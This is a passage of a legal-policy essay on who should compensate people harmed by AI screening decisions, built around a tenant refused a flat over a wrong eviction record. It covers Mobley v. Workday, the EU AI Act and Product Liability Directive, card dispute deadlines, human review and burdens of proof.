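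In *Algorithm as Agent*, a 2026 essay in the *Stanford Law Review*, Chang argues that agency law requires only a right of control, which an employer has because it can switch a feature off, override a result or end the contract, even if it rarely does. Chang would decide whether the vendor is an agent by how much weight the software's output carries in practice. The vendor is an agent if recruiters almost never depart from a recommendation, but not if they treat it as one consideration among several.

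This test is sensible, but an applicant cannot see how heavily a recruiter relied on the software, which was also Ana's difficulty with *SCHUFA*. Chang suggests looking at signs visible to outsiders, such as a vendor's advertising about how much reviewing time its product saves, or rejections that arrive too fast for a person to have made them.

The agency theory probably wouldn't apply to the developer. Chang argues that a company that publishes a model for anyone to download is not the agent of an employer that uses the model, because the employer has not delegated anything to the company. A developer that licenses its model to an integrator has a stronger connection to the decision, but the employer still hasn't delegated any hiring work to it.

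### From certification to the 2026 rulings

In May 2025 the case grew from five people into a potential mass claim when the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed the plaintiffs to notify other applicants of the age claim and invite them to join (*Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, 2025). The collective covers people aged 40 and over who applied through Workday from 24 September 2020 onwards and whom Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend. Either the employer must have received that result or Workday must have rejected the applicant automatically.

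Workday objected that it doesn't recommend anyone and that employers choose whether to switch on its AI features. The judge pointed to one feature that rates applicants' skills as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", and thought someone rated "low" could count as not recommended. Employers that had left the features off were already outside the definition. Workday also warned that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period. The judge replied that the number of people allegedly harmed was no reason not to tell them. In July 2025 she added two features from HiredScore, which Workday had bought the year before.

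The order shows why a claim against an integrator can help people who could not succeed alone. Workday can see which customers used the AI features, and it can look up applicants' scores with the customer's consent. Its contracts normally bar it from reading applicants' personal data but make an exception for court orders. A rejected applicant has none of this information.

Progress since then has been slow, partly because of delays on the plaintiffs' side. In January 2026, two days before the plaintiffs' motion for a wider class action was due, the judge issued an *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* because counsel appeared to have gathered little of the necessary evidence.

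HR Dive reports that in March 2026 Judge Lin rejected Workday's argument that the age discrimination law does not protect job applicants. She dismissed some of the claims under California law and one plaintiff's disability claim, but allowed the plaintiffs to rewrite them. Bussing concludes in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that the order changed very little.

The ruling of 22 June 2026 was more important for redress. Workday argued that, under California law, it could be liable as an agent only if its customers were liable. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, the judge held that an agent is directly liable for its own part in the regulated activity. Mobley's California claim had failed in 2024 partly because he had not alleged that any particular employer discriminated against him.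 Someone suing an agent directly does not have to build a case against the employer first.

The judge also accepted that California law could apply to applicants in other states, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. A vendor may therefore be held liable under its home state's law for rejections across the country.

On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to refuse the class action and to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out its arguments. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of those people, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data did not include it. It also says the applicants report the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that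 had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. If that comparison holds up, it would be a serious problem for the plaintiffs, because the feature cannot have caused rejections at employers that had not switched it on. The judge has not ruled on these arguments.

The hearing is on 9 March 2027, more than four years after Mobley sued, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminates. A case like this may change how a vendor behaves, but no one would bring one to recover $2,400. Employers can also face claims in the meantime, and Fellows (2026), in *The Workday AI litigation moves forward*, expects them to remain targets because they usually make the final decision.

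### SafeRent and other claims against screening companies

Mary Louis brought a similar case in housing against SafeRent, which scored rental applicants. SafeRent argued that the federal Fair Housing Act did not apply to it because landlords made the decisions. In July 2023 a federal court in Massachusetts allowed the housing discrimination claims to go ahead. SafeRent settled in 2024 without admitting liability, and agreed that for five years it would not score applicants who use housing vouchers unless an independent organisation had validated the score.

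That promise could protect voucher holders who apply to any landlord using SafeRent's scores, whereas a claim against Louis's landlord alone could have changed only that landlord's decisions. The case is weaker as a precedent, because a settlement does not bind other screening companies and the 2023 ruling came before any trial. Like Mobley's case, it concerned discrimination, so Ana would need to show that a false eviction entry disadvantaged a protected group before she could use either route.

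Her reliance on the accuracy rules for consumer reports may be spreading to hiring cases. In *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in California in January 2026, job applicants argue that the Fair Credit Reporting Act covers Eightfold, a hiring vendor. Chang suggests they avoided the agent theory because Eightfold only makes recommendations for a recruiter to review.

### When a firm takes on the provider's duties

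Article 25 of the EU AI Act deals with firms that change roles. The Act puts its heaviest duties, such as risk management, testing and technical documentation, on the provider of a high-risk system. An integrator that builds a screening product on a general-purpose model and sells it under its own name is already the provider of that product. Under Article 25, an integrator or deployer also becomes the provider if it does any of the following:

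- puts its own name or trademark on an existing high-risk system, although a contract can allocate the duties differently
- substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk
- changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk

Suppose Ana's property manager pastes applications into a general-purpose chatbot and asks it to judge whether people can afford the rent. If that counts as assessing creditworthiness, which is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, the manager could become the provider of a high-risk system and take on a provider's duties. The chatbot's original provider would no longer have those duties for that use, but it would have to supply the necessary information and technical help unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. For uses on the list, these rules start in December 2027.

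Article 25 affects Ana mostly through regulators. She could complain to the national authority that supervises the product, but the AI Act gives her no right to compensation. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and later withdrew it. Mozilla says the withdrawal leaves people and businesses with different rules across the 27 member states.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, applies to claims for compensation. A defendant that developed, modified or used AI cannot defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law therefore covers the developer, the integrator and the deployer. According to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), Connecticut has a narrower rule for employers facing discrimination claims, in force since October 2026.

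AB 316 removes only one defence, that the software acted independently. Ana's property manager could still argue that its own conduct did not cause her loss, that it could not have foreseen the error, or that the integrator was at fault. The law expressly preserves these defences, so the three firms can still blame one another.

### Duties that follow each firm's role

BSA, a trade association for business software companies, argues in *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain* that the law should give each firm duties that match what it knows and controls. The deployer, for example, is best placed to arrange human oversight, check results and receive complaints. BSA argues that assigning duties this way protects consumers better, and that firms cannot comply with duties over things they do not control.

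This is a strong argument about prevention. A law requiring the developer to check Ana's file would achieve nothing, since the developer has never seen it. But if the same argument decided who must compensate Ana, she would need to know which firm did what, and she sees only the refusal.

The report that Mozilla commissioned from the law professor Beatriz Botero Arcila starts from this lack of information. It mainly proposes that firms along the chain share responsibility where someone can show fault, and that the law ease or shift the burden of proof and give the injured person better access to evidence. For some cases it recommends stricter rules, such as liability without fault. The main proposal keeps the link between fault and payment that BSA wants, but the victim would no longer have to trace the fault unaided.

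BSA supports its case with privacy law, which separates the "controller" that decides why and how to use personal data from the "processor" that handles data on its instructions. The GDPR gives the two different duties, but under Article 82, when several of them are responsible for the same damage, each owes the injured person the whole amount and can then recover the others' shares. A firm avoids liability only by proving that it was not in any way responsible. The GDPR therefore supports separate duties for preventing harm, but not a rule that leaves the victim to work out which firm was responsible.

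A rule for tenant screening could follow the same pattern by making the property manager and the integrator each liable to Ana for the full $2,400, which lawyers call joint and several liability. Her notice would already name both firms. She could go to the property manager first, and to the integrator if the manager had closed or was too small to pay. If the developer's model caused the error, the developer would have to answer to those two firms, which are much better placed than Ana to prove it. The main drawback is that careful landlords would sometimes have to pay first and try to recover the money from their supplier later. A rule-maker could reduce that burden by exempting the smallest landlords, as long as the integrator remained fully liable for the reports it supplied to them.

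## Deadlines, temporary relief and human review

Ana could phone the property manager on the day of the refusal and explain that the eviction isn't hers, but no US federal law sets a deadline for the manager to reply, and the manager can let the flat to someone else in the meantime. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the integrator must usually finish investigating a disputed entry within 30 days, but Ana will probably have signed the other lease by then.

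Bank customers have better protection. US law sets deadlines for banks to respond when a customer disputes a payment, and it specifies whether the bank or the customer goes without the money in the meantime.

### Disputing a credit card charge

The Fair Credit Billing Act of 1974 covers mistakes on credit card bills. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets the detailed rules in Regulation Z, *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution*. Billing errors include wrong amounts, unauthorised charges, and charges for goods that never arrived or that the customer refused. Complaints about the quality of something the customer accepted do not count.

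Say the lamp shop charges Ana $100 twice, and her billing cycle is the calendar month.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The issuer sends the first statement that shows the second charge |
| 10 March | The issuer receives Ana's written notice, well before the 60-day limit of 30 April |
| 9 April | Last day for the issuer to acknowledge the notice, 30 days after receiving it |
| 31 May | Last day for the issuer to decide, after two complete billing cycles (April and May) |

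The issuer can never take more than 90 days, which in this case would be 8 June.

Until the issuer decides, Ana doesn't have to pay the disputed $100 or any interest on it. The issuer cannot try to collect the money, report her as late to a credit bureau, or close her account for withholding it. It can show the charge on her statement if it tells her she doesn't have to pay yet, and it can count the $100 against her credit limit. If it rejects her claim after a reasonable investigation, it must explain why in writing, send her the documents if she asks, and give her at least 10 days to pay before reporting her as late.

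After the 31 May deadline, the issuer cannot take back a credit it has given Ana for the error, even if the shop then proves that she bought two lamps. If the issuer never sends its explanation, it generally has to credit her the $100.

The penalties are weaker. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 1666. Correction of billing errors*, an issuer that breaks the rules forfeits at most $50 of the disputed sum. Customers can also sue for their actual losses, twice any finance charge on the transaction, and legal costs, according to Law360's *Unpacking the Increasingly Popular Fair Credit Billing Act* (2024). But the article notes that the Act mostly regulates procedure. An issuer that follows every step and still reaches the wrong answer faces little liability under it. A law that required Ana's property manager only to "review" her complaint would have the same weakness.

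### Disputing a debit card payment

If Ana paid for the lamp with a debit card, the extra $100 has already left her account, so a right to withhold payment would not help her. Regulation E, which covers debit cards and electronic transfers, deals with this in *§ 1005.11 Procedures for resolving errors*. She again has 60 days from the statement to complain, but she can do so by phone.

The bank then has 10 business days to decide whether an error occurred. If it needs longer, it can take up to 45 days from her notice, or 90 days if she paid at a shop's till, but it must put the $100 back into her account within the first 10 business days and let her use it freely. The 90-day limit also applies to payments that began abroad and to new accounts (Benton, 2025, *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E*).

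If the bank finds an error, it must correct it within one business day. If it finds none, it must explain its finding in writing and can take the credit back. For five business days after telling her, it must still honour cheques and regular payments that the credit would have covered, without charging her for the overdraft.

The bank can ask Ana to confirm a phone complaint in writing, and it need not give her the credit if she doesn't do so within 10 business days. It can also hold back up to $50 if it has good reason to think that someone else made the payment. But it cannot delay the investigation while it waits for her letter, and when a customer denies authorising a payment, the bank has to prove that the customer authorised it. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution and Liability Limitations Under Regulations E and Z* reports that examiners continue to find violations of these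 procedures.

### Who bears the cost of delay

A bank loses nothing by being slow while it holds Ana's $100. Once it has to credit her account, Ana can pay her bills, and the bank loses the use of the money for as long as it delays.

The bank also risks losing the credit if Ana spends it and closes her account before the bank decides against her. FinTech Futures' *CFPB Field Hearing* describes this as a bigger problem with prepaid cards, because the customer usually has no other account the bank could recover the money from. It advises banks to resolve as many disputes as they can before the credit falls due. A rule-maker would also want disputes resolved quickly, and the temporary credit achieves this without anyone having to prove that a bank was too slow.

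In May 2020, during the pandemic, the CFPB (2020) relaxed the time limit for credit card investigations but kept the ban on collecting the disputed sum. It ended the relaxation the following April in its *Rescission of Statement of Policy on Supervisory and Enforcement Practices* (2021). These priorities make sense because a customer who still has her money can wait an extra month for an answer much more easily than one who has already paid.

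### Temporary relief from an AI decision

A bank can refund $100 at any time, but a firm that has refused someone a flat or a job can offer temporary relief only while the flat or job is still available.

| Decision | Temporary relief | When it becomes impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Tenancy refused | The manager keeps the flat open for a few days | Another tenant signs the lease |
| Benefit cut | The agency keeps paying the old amount | Almost never |
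| Job application rejected | The employer interviews the applicant with the others | The employer fills the post |
| Loan refused | The lender keeps the application and the quoted rate open | The purchase falls through |

Benefit cuts are the easiest case for temporary relief, because the person already has something to keep. Columbia University's *Contestability and Law* recounts *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), in which the US Supreme Court ruled that New York City had to hold a full hearing before ending John Kelly's welfare payments. Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, has a similar rule. Someone who asks for a hearing before a cut takes effect can generally keep her services until the decision, though the state may try to recover the cost if she loses. Even governments don't always have to hold a hearing first. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the same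 court allowed officials to stop disability payments before a hearing, partly because it thought the recipients were less likely than people on welfare to depend on the payments to survive.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires American employers to send an applicant a copy of her background report before rejecting her because of it. The Act doesn't specify how long they must then wait, but they commonly wait about five business days. An applicant who finds another person's conviction in the report can object while the job is still open. Landlords have no equivalent duty, so Ana would hear about the eviction only after the refusal.

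If the flat lets for $1,500 a month, holding it for Ana would cost the manager $50 a day in lost rent. A two-day hold costs $100 and could save Ana $2,250, so it is worthwhile if more than about 4% of the complaints that trigger it turn out to be right ($100 ÷ $2,250). For a ten-day hold, which costs $500, the threshold is about 22%. The true cost may be lower, because the next tenant often wouldn't have moved in straight away. On these figures, a short hold and a quick check would be better than the 30 days the integrator has now.

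Two days is a realistic limit for Ana's case because someone only has to compare the name and date of birth in the court record with those on her application. Health insurers have similar limits for harder questions. Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to the US public insurance scheme for older people, must decide an urgent appeal within 72 hours.

Without some limit, every refused applicant might ask for a hold, so a rule-maker can require a specific reason. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) distinguishes evidence that shows a serious possibility of error, which is enough to start a review, from evidence strong enough to overturn the decision. Temporary relief should depend on the lower standard. Ana could meet it by saying that she has never been evicted and that the case number belongs to someone else. An applicant who says only that the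 score seems unfair would not meet it. Regulation Z also sets a low threshold, requiring a cardholder only to give her reasons, as far as she can, for believing that the bill is wrong.

Once another tenant has signed, the manager can no longer hold the home for Ana, and the closest substitute is money. The firm could pay her the extra $250 a month until it decided her complaint, which would cost $750 over a 90-day investigation. But if it rejected the complaint, a property manager would have to ask Ana for a refund, whereas a bank that rejects a claim can take its credit back out of the customer's account. A rule requiring these payments would suit the integrator better than a small landlord, because the integrator has the records needed to settle the complaint quickly.

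Once a job or flat has gone to someone else, a short deadline for the decision helps more than temporary relief. An employer could also offer a wrongly rejected applicant an interview for its next vacancy, and a property manager could offer the next available flat, but a later offer doesn't help someone who needs a home this month.

### Four designs for a right to contest

A legislature could write these deadlines into law or simply declare that people may challenge AI decisions. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) sorts the options into four designs based on two questions.

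The first is who settles the details. Under what they call a contestation rule, the law itself fixes them in advance, including the notice, the time limit for complaining and the time limit for replying. A contestation standard "merely states that there is a right to contest" and leaves the details to whoever applies it later, which may be the firm itself. The second question is whether the law provides only a process or also the grounds on which a person can win. Applied to Ana, the four designs might read:

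| | Process only | Process and grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Ana can complain within 60 days, and the manager must reply within two business days | The same, and the manager must withdraw a refusal based on another person's record |
| Standard | Ana can contest the refusal | Ana can contest a refusal based on inaccurate data |

The article examines four existing systems: the right to contest automated decisions under the GDPR, the US procedure for removing copyright-infringing material from websites, the EU's "right to be forgotten", and the Fair Credit Billing Act. The GDPR provision is a standard because it gives almost no detail on how a person can contest a decision. Kaminski and Urban observed in 2021 that regulators had not yet given meaningful guidance on what it required.

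The billing law is clearly a rule. It also lists the errors that count, which puts it towards the "grounds" side, even though it mostly regulates procedure. The law is a useful example because a private company decides the dispute, and card issuers have followed a statutory procedure since the 1970s. Much of the legal thinking about fair hearings concerns governments, and a common objection to extending it to businesses is that they decide too many cases too quickly for similar procedures to work. From their four systems together, Kaminski and Urban conclude that a right to contest AI decisions has merit even when a private firm makes them. The elements they recommend, as *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* summarises them, are meaningful notice and explanation, an opportunity for human review, and a way to correct wrong outcomes.

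*Federal Rules of Platform Procedure* (Van Loo, 2020) compares card companies and credit bureaus with platforms such as Amazon and Airbnb. Federal law requires card companies and credit bureaus to give timely notice and investigate reasonably, while the platforms have almost complete freedom in how they settle disputes between their users. Ana is dealing with one firm of each type, since the integrator has a statutory duty to investigate and the property manager does not.

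For tenancies, a rule seems better than a standard. A standard would adapt more easily to new products, but Ana needs to know today whether the manager must keep the flat open, and a court's later view of what was reasonable would come too late. However, one set of deadlines cannot cover every use of AI. Two days would be far too short for a disputed medical assessment, so a legislature would have to set limits for each sector, as it did for credit and debit cards.

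### How well human reviewers catch errors

Laws on AI decisions often make human review the remedy, as Colorado's does. Whether it would help Ana depends on what the reviewer looks at.

People who review an algorithm's advice tend to follow it. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose between job candidates using simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with neutral advice, participants picked candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, they favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. Human review therefore gave rejected candidates little protection in this experiment, though recruiters might do better because they are responsible for real hires.

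The wider evidence on human review is more mixed. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were concentrated in decision tasks. But where people alone outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and today's models are far stronger, so people probably outperform AI on fewer tasks now, though checking a fact that the software never had is likely to remain one of them.

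*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), a study of child-protection workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, supports that reading. The workers used a risk score to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault caused the system to display wrong scores for some families. The workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though they did not know about the fault. They could compare the score with the caller's account and the family's records.

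If Ana's property manager only reopens the screening report, they will see the same eviction and low score and will probably confirm the refusal. The court record would show them that the eviction case lists another person's date of birth. A useful right to human review would therefore require the reviewer to check the disputed fact against its original source, and would give the reviewer the power to change the result.

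The reviewer also needs time to examine each case. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, a US health insurer, had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program called PXDX had checked each test against a list of approved diagnoses and passed the mismatches to the doctors in batches, so a qualified human had nominally reviewed every refusal. Cigna said that the program was simple sorting technology that used no AI and sped up payments to doctors.

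A property manager has a conflict of interest when it reconsiders its own refusal. A card issuer reviewing a disputed charge has less of one, because it didn't sell the item and can often pass the loss back to the shop. Medicare Advantage partly addresses this problem by requiring a plan that rejects a patient's appeal to send the case to an independent reviewer, even if the patient doesn't ask. Sending every $2,400 dispute to an outside reviewer might cost too much, but it could be affordable to send the few in which the manager and the applicant still disagree about a court record.

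### How rarely people appeal

Health insurance also provides the best figures on how many people use a right of appeal. KFF, a US health-policy research organisation, counted nearly 50 million requests for advance approval of treatment under Medicare Advantage in 2023. Insurers refused 3.2 million of them, wholly or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.7% of those refusals, and 81.7% of the appeals succeeded at least partly, so appeals changed fewer than one refusal in ten.

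Appeals were even rarer in insurance plans sold through HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace. KFF found that patients appealed fewer than 1% of the in-network claims that insurers denied in 2023. Insurers reversed the denial in 44% of those appeals.

The four-in-five success rate for Medicare Advantage appeals overstates the share of refusals that were wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal and some appeals succeed because a doctor sends in a missing document. The US health department's inspector general produced a better estimate by examining a sample of refusals from one week in June 2019, whether or not the patients had appealed. In that sample, 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. That is still a lot of patients, and most people who are refused never challenge the decision.

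None of these figures separates decisions that used AI from those that did not. The clearest allegation about AI is in a lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs say patients win more than 90% of appeals against refusals based on the tool, but only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. UnitedHealth says it does not use the tool to make coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge allowed part of the case to continue, without ruling on whether the plaintiffs' figures were right. The health figures are therefore weak evidence of how often AI is at fault, though they are good evidence of how people behave when an institution refuses them.

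If wrongly refused tenants behaved like Medicare Advantage patients, about 12 in every 100 would complain. Tenants might complain even less, because patients often have a doctor who can appeal for them, while Ana has nobody. Tenants also have less reason to persist once they find another home. Even a well-run complaints process would leave the other 88 with the wrong decision. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* notes that a single challenge can uncover an error that affects many people, but the firm has to look for the other people affected.

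For this reason, some of the checking should happen before anyone is refused. The law could require landlords to send applicants the screening report and wait two business days before refusing them, as employers already do with background reports. Ana would then see the eviction on her report while the flat was still available. For applicants who don't read the report, the law could require the manager or the integrator to compare the date of birth in the court record with the one on the application whenever an eviction would lead to a refusal. This would take a few minutes and protect people who would never have complained.

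## Who must prove what, and who must hand over the evidence

Suppose the property manager checks the court record and accepts that the eviction isn't Ana's. By then someone else has moved in, so Ana asks for her $2,400. The manager replies that it might have refused her anyway, and that the mistake was the integrator's.

If Ana sues, the burden of proof decides who loses when the evidence is unclear. It normally falls on the person making the claim. In American and English civil cases, Ana has to show that each fact she relies on is more likely true than not. A rule-maker can help her by telling courts to presume a fact unless the firm disproves it, or by requiring the firm to hand over its records.

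### Four facts in dispute

Ana's claim depends on four facts, and different people hold the evidence for each.

| Fact in dispute | Evidence | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| The manager used AI | The order for the report, the invoice | Property manager and integrator |
| The report was wrong | The court record, Ana's identity documents | Ana, once she has the case number |
| The report caused the refusal | The cut-off, the manager's notes, the other applications | Property manager |
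| Whose error it was | How the product matched the two people, what the model read in the court papers | Integrator and developer |

The manager knows whether it used AI, but Ana can only guess. The answer often won't matter, because a false eviction record does the same damage if a clerk typed it in. A rule covering every screening report, whatever software produced it, would remove the dispute over whether AI was used.

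It is reasonable to expect Ana to prove that the report was wrong, because she can use the case number in her notice to find the court record.

Only the manager knows why it refused Ana. Once she has shown that the manager had the false report when it decided, the manager should have to prove that it would have refused her anyway. A manager that wrote down its reasons at the time can do this quickly.

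Ana's claim is harder if other people wanted the flat. Suppose she was one of four equally suitable applicants, so that she had a 25% chance even with a clean report. Under the ordinary standard she would receive nothing, because she probably wouldn't have got the flat. A court could instead value the lost chance at a quarter of $2,400, or $600. The English Court of Appeal did something similar in *Chaplin v Hicks* (1911), a contract case in which a theatre manager had wrongly left a woman out of the final stage of a contest, where 50 finalists competed for 12 engagements. Valuing the chance would matter more for jobs, where hundreds of people may apply.

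Ana has almost no way of proving whose error it was. She would need the integrator's matching records to show that it merged two files, or the model's output from before the merge to show that the developer's model misread the court papers.

Suppose she has an 80% chance of proving each of the other three facts, and that these chances are independent. She would prove all three about 51% of the time, so her claim would be worth about $1,229 before costs. If she also had to guess which of the three firms was at fault, it would be worth about $410.

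Ana should therefore have to prove that the report was wrong, but not who made the error. The firm that compensates her can settle that question with the others, using contracts and technical records she doesn't have.

### What a bank has to prove

Bank customers have a similar problem. If $100 disappears from Ana's account, she knows that she didn't make the payment, but not whether a thief, a dishonest shop assistant or a fault at the bank caused the loss.

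In the US, a bank customer who disputes an electronic transfer as unauthorised doesn't have to identify who was at fault. If the dispute reaches court, 15 U.S.C. 1693g(b) requires the bank to prove that she authorised the transfer. If it can't, even because nobody can establish what happened, the bank bears the loss, except for any part it can charge her. That part is usually up to $50 if she reports a lost card within two business days of noticing the loss, and up to $500 if she takes longer. To charge her, the bank has to prove that the conditions for doing so were met, including that it gave her the required information about her liability.

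Article 72 of the EU's second Payment Services Directive is more specific about the evidence. The payment provider must prove that it authenticated the disputed payment and recorded it accurately, and that no technical breakdown affected it. A record that someone used the card is not necessarily enough to prove that the customer authorised the payment, or acted fraudulently or with gross negligence.

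The word "necessarily" leaves courts some discretion. In 2016 Germany's Federal Court of Justice, applying the same rule from the earlier Directive, held that a court could still infer authorisation from the bank's records, but only if the security system was practically impossible to defeat and the bank showed that the system had worked properly in that case.

The integrator in Ana's case might produce a log showing a 94% match between her and the evicted tenant. Like a record that a correct PIN was entered, the log would be evidence that the system worked as designed, but not that Ana was the tenant. A rule that let the integrator win by proving that its software ran normally would protect it when the design itself was at fault.

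Article 72 also covers a short chain of firms, in which a customer pays through a separate company that starts the transfer from her bank account. If she denies authorising the payment, her bank refunds her first. The other company must then compensate the bank if it was responsible, and it has to prove that nothing went wrong in the part it handled. Under the same rule, the developer in Ana's case would have to prove that its model read the court papers correctly, and the integrator would have to prove that it matched them to the right person.

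### Evidence agreed in advance

Some people buy a lamp online and then tell their bank that they didn't. Since April 2023, Visa's "compelling evidence" rules have specified what an online merchant can show to defeat such a claim:

- two earlier purchases on the same card, made 120 to 365 days before the dispute, that nobody reported as fraud
- at least two details that match across all three purchases, from the customer's login, delivery address, internet address and device
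- an internet address or device among the matching details

Suppose Ana disputes a charge for a lamp in October. The shop shows that she bought a rug in March and a clock in May using the same login and phone. The loss then moves back to her card issuer, and nobody has to judge whether she is honest.

The list will sometimes give the wrong answer, for instance if Ana's brother borrowed her phone, and an AI agent that shops for her would complicate it further. But with the list, merchants know which records to keep before any dispute begins, and both banks can predict the result.

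A list for refused tenancies could set out what Ana has to send and what would defeat her claim:

| Fact in dispute | Ana sends | Defeats her claim | Does not defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager used a screening report | Her refusal notice or a receipt for the screening fee | Records showing that the manager ordered no report, or received it after refusing her | A statement that a person made the final decision |
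| The eviction is someone else's | Proof of identity and a signed statement | A court record that matches her on two details, one of them her date of birth or an official identity number | A matching name, or the product's own match score |
| The eviction led to the refusal | The dates of the report and the refusal | A reason the manager recorded before refusing her and applied to other applicants | A reason the manager first gave after she complained |
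| Whose error it was | Nothing | Nothing | Proof that another firm made the mistake |

The list requires a date of birth or identity number because a father and son can share a name and an address. Two strangers can also share a common name and a date of birth, so Ana should still be able to dispute a match with other evidence, such as a lease showing that she lived in another city at the time.

Many court records leave out dates of birth. An integrator that reported evictions from those records would lose disputes even when it had the right person, and it might stop reporting them. Landlords would then miss some real evictions. That seems acceptable, because an integrator shouldn't report that someone was evicted if it can't tell that person apart from someone else.

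In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a consumer reporting agency to delete or correct a disputed entry that it cannot verify. Compensation is harder to get, because the agency is liable only if its procedures were unreasonable. Some courts, however, expect the agency to show that its procedures were reasonable once the consumer has shown that the report was wrong.

### Software as a product

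The EU has made a similar change for injuries and damaged property. Its new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), replaces a 1985 law and makes manufacturers pay for damage caused by defective products even if they were careful. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

Software now expressly counts as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. Its developer, including the provider of an AI system, counts as a manufacturer. A manufacturer remains responsible for defects that arise after the sale from updates or machine learning under its control.

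Suppose Ana buys a smart heater that runs on another company's AI model. The model misreads the room temperature, and the heater burns $2,400 worth of her furniture. The heater's manufacturer is liable for the whole product, including the parts it bought from other companies. The model's developer is also liable if a defect in its model made the heater defective. Ana can claim the full $2,400 from either of them, and neither can use a contract to reduce what it owes her.

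The developer isn't liable if it proves that the defect came from the heater's design or from instructions that the manufacturer gave it. The Directive also doesn't cover the developer if it supplied the model as free and open-source software and not as part of a business. The heater's manufacturer alone would then be liable for the model. Releasing a model free of charge isn't enough for this exemption, because a company can give software away as part of its business.

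Whichever firm pays Ana can seek repayment from the other under national law. The Directive makes an exception for small software companies, which can have a manufacturer agree not to seek repayment from them. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, reports that the German and Slovak bills omitted this exception. The German government considered it unnecessary because ordinary contract law already allowed such agreements.

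A business that merely uses a product is generally not liable under the Directive, so most property managers would fall outside it. A manager that developed its own screening software would count as a manufacturer. If an injured person cannot identify a liable firm in the EU, she can ask the shop to name one or to name its own supplier. A shop that fails to do so within a month becomes liable itself. A similar rule for landlords would help in Ana's case, because it would give them a strong reason to know who supplied their screening report.

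### Court-ordered disclosure and presumptions

Under the Directive, the injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but she has more help than before.

Once Ana has sued the heater's manufacturer and presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence if she asks. The order can cover only what is necessary and proportionate. The court can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an easily understood form, which may mean compiling new documents. The manufacturer can ask for evidence from Ana on similar terms.

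The court must presume that the heater was defective if any of these is true:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence it was required to disclose
- Ana shows that the heater broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage she suffered
- Ana shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal use

If the heater was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court also presumes that one caused the other.

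A broader presumption applies when proof is still excessively difficult after disclosure, particularly because the technology is complex. Ana then only needs to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. She doesn't have to explain how the AI works or why its workings make the case difficult. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions with its own evidence.

How much this helps depends on the country. National law often requires a high degree of probability, according to the Directive's preamble, and "likely" is an easier test in those countries. The change may help little in Ireland, where claimants already need to prove only that something is more likely than not.

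Ana can use the Directive's disclosure rule only after she has started a court case, because the Directive leaves disclosure before trial to national law. The rule covers the defendant's evidence but not evidence held by firms outside the case, so if she sued only the heater's manufacturer, she might never see the developer's test results. Joint liability partly solves this, because she can sue both.

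### National laws at the December 2026 deadline

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law. In its August 2026 survey, *EU Product Liability Directive*, the law firm Reed Smith reported that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken early steps and five had made no known public progress.

Germany has since joined the first group. Its parliament passed the law on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). In Austria, consultation on a ministry's draft ended on 12 November, and by 4 December the government had not sent a bill to parliament. Sweden was also set to miss the deadline, with a proposed start date of 1 January 2027 (Riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026).

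A directive binds governments and does not by itself impose duties on private companies. If a country is late in putting the Directive into national law, a person injured there will generally have to rely on the old law when suing a manufacturer, though courts must interpret that law in line with the Directive as far as they can.

The new rules cover products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. According to Reed Smith, the published text originally gave the date as 9 December and the EU corrected it. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but an update that substantially modifies existing software can make it a new product.

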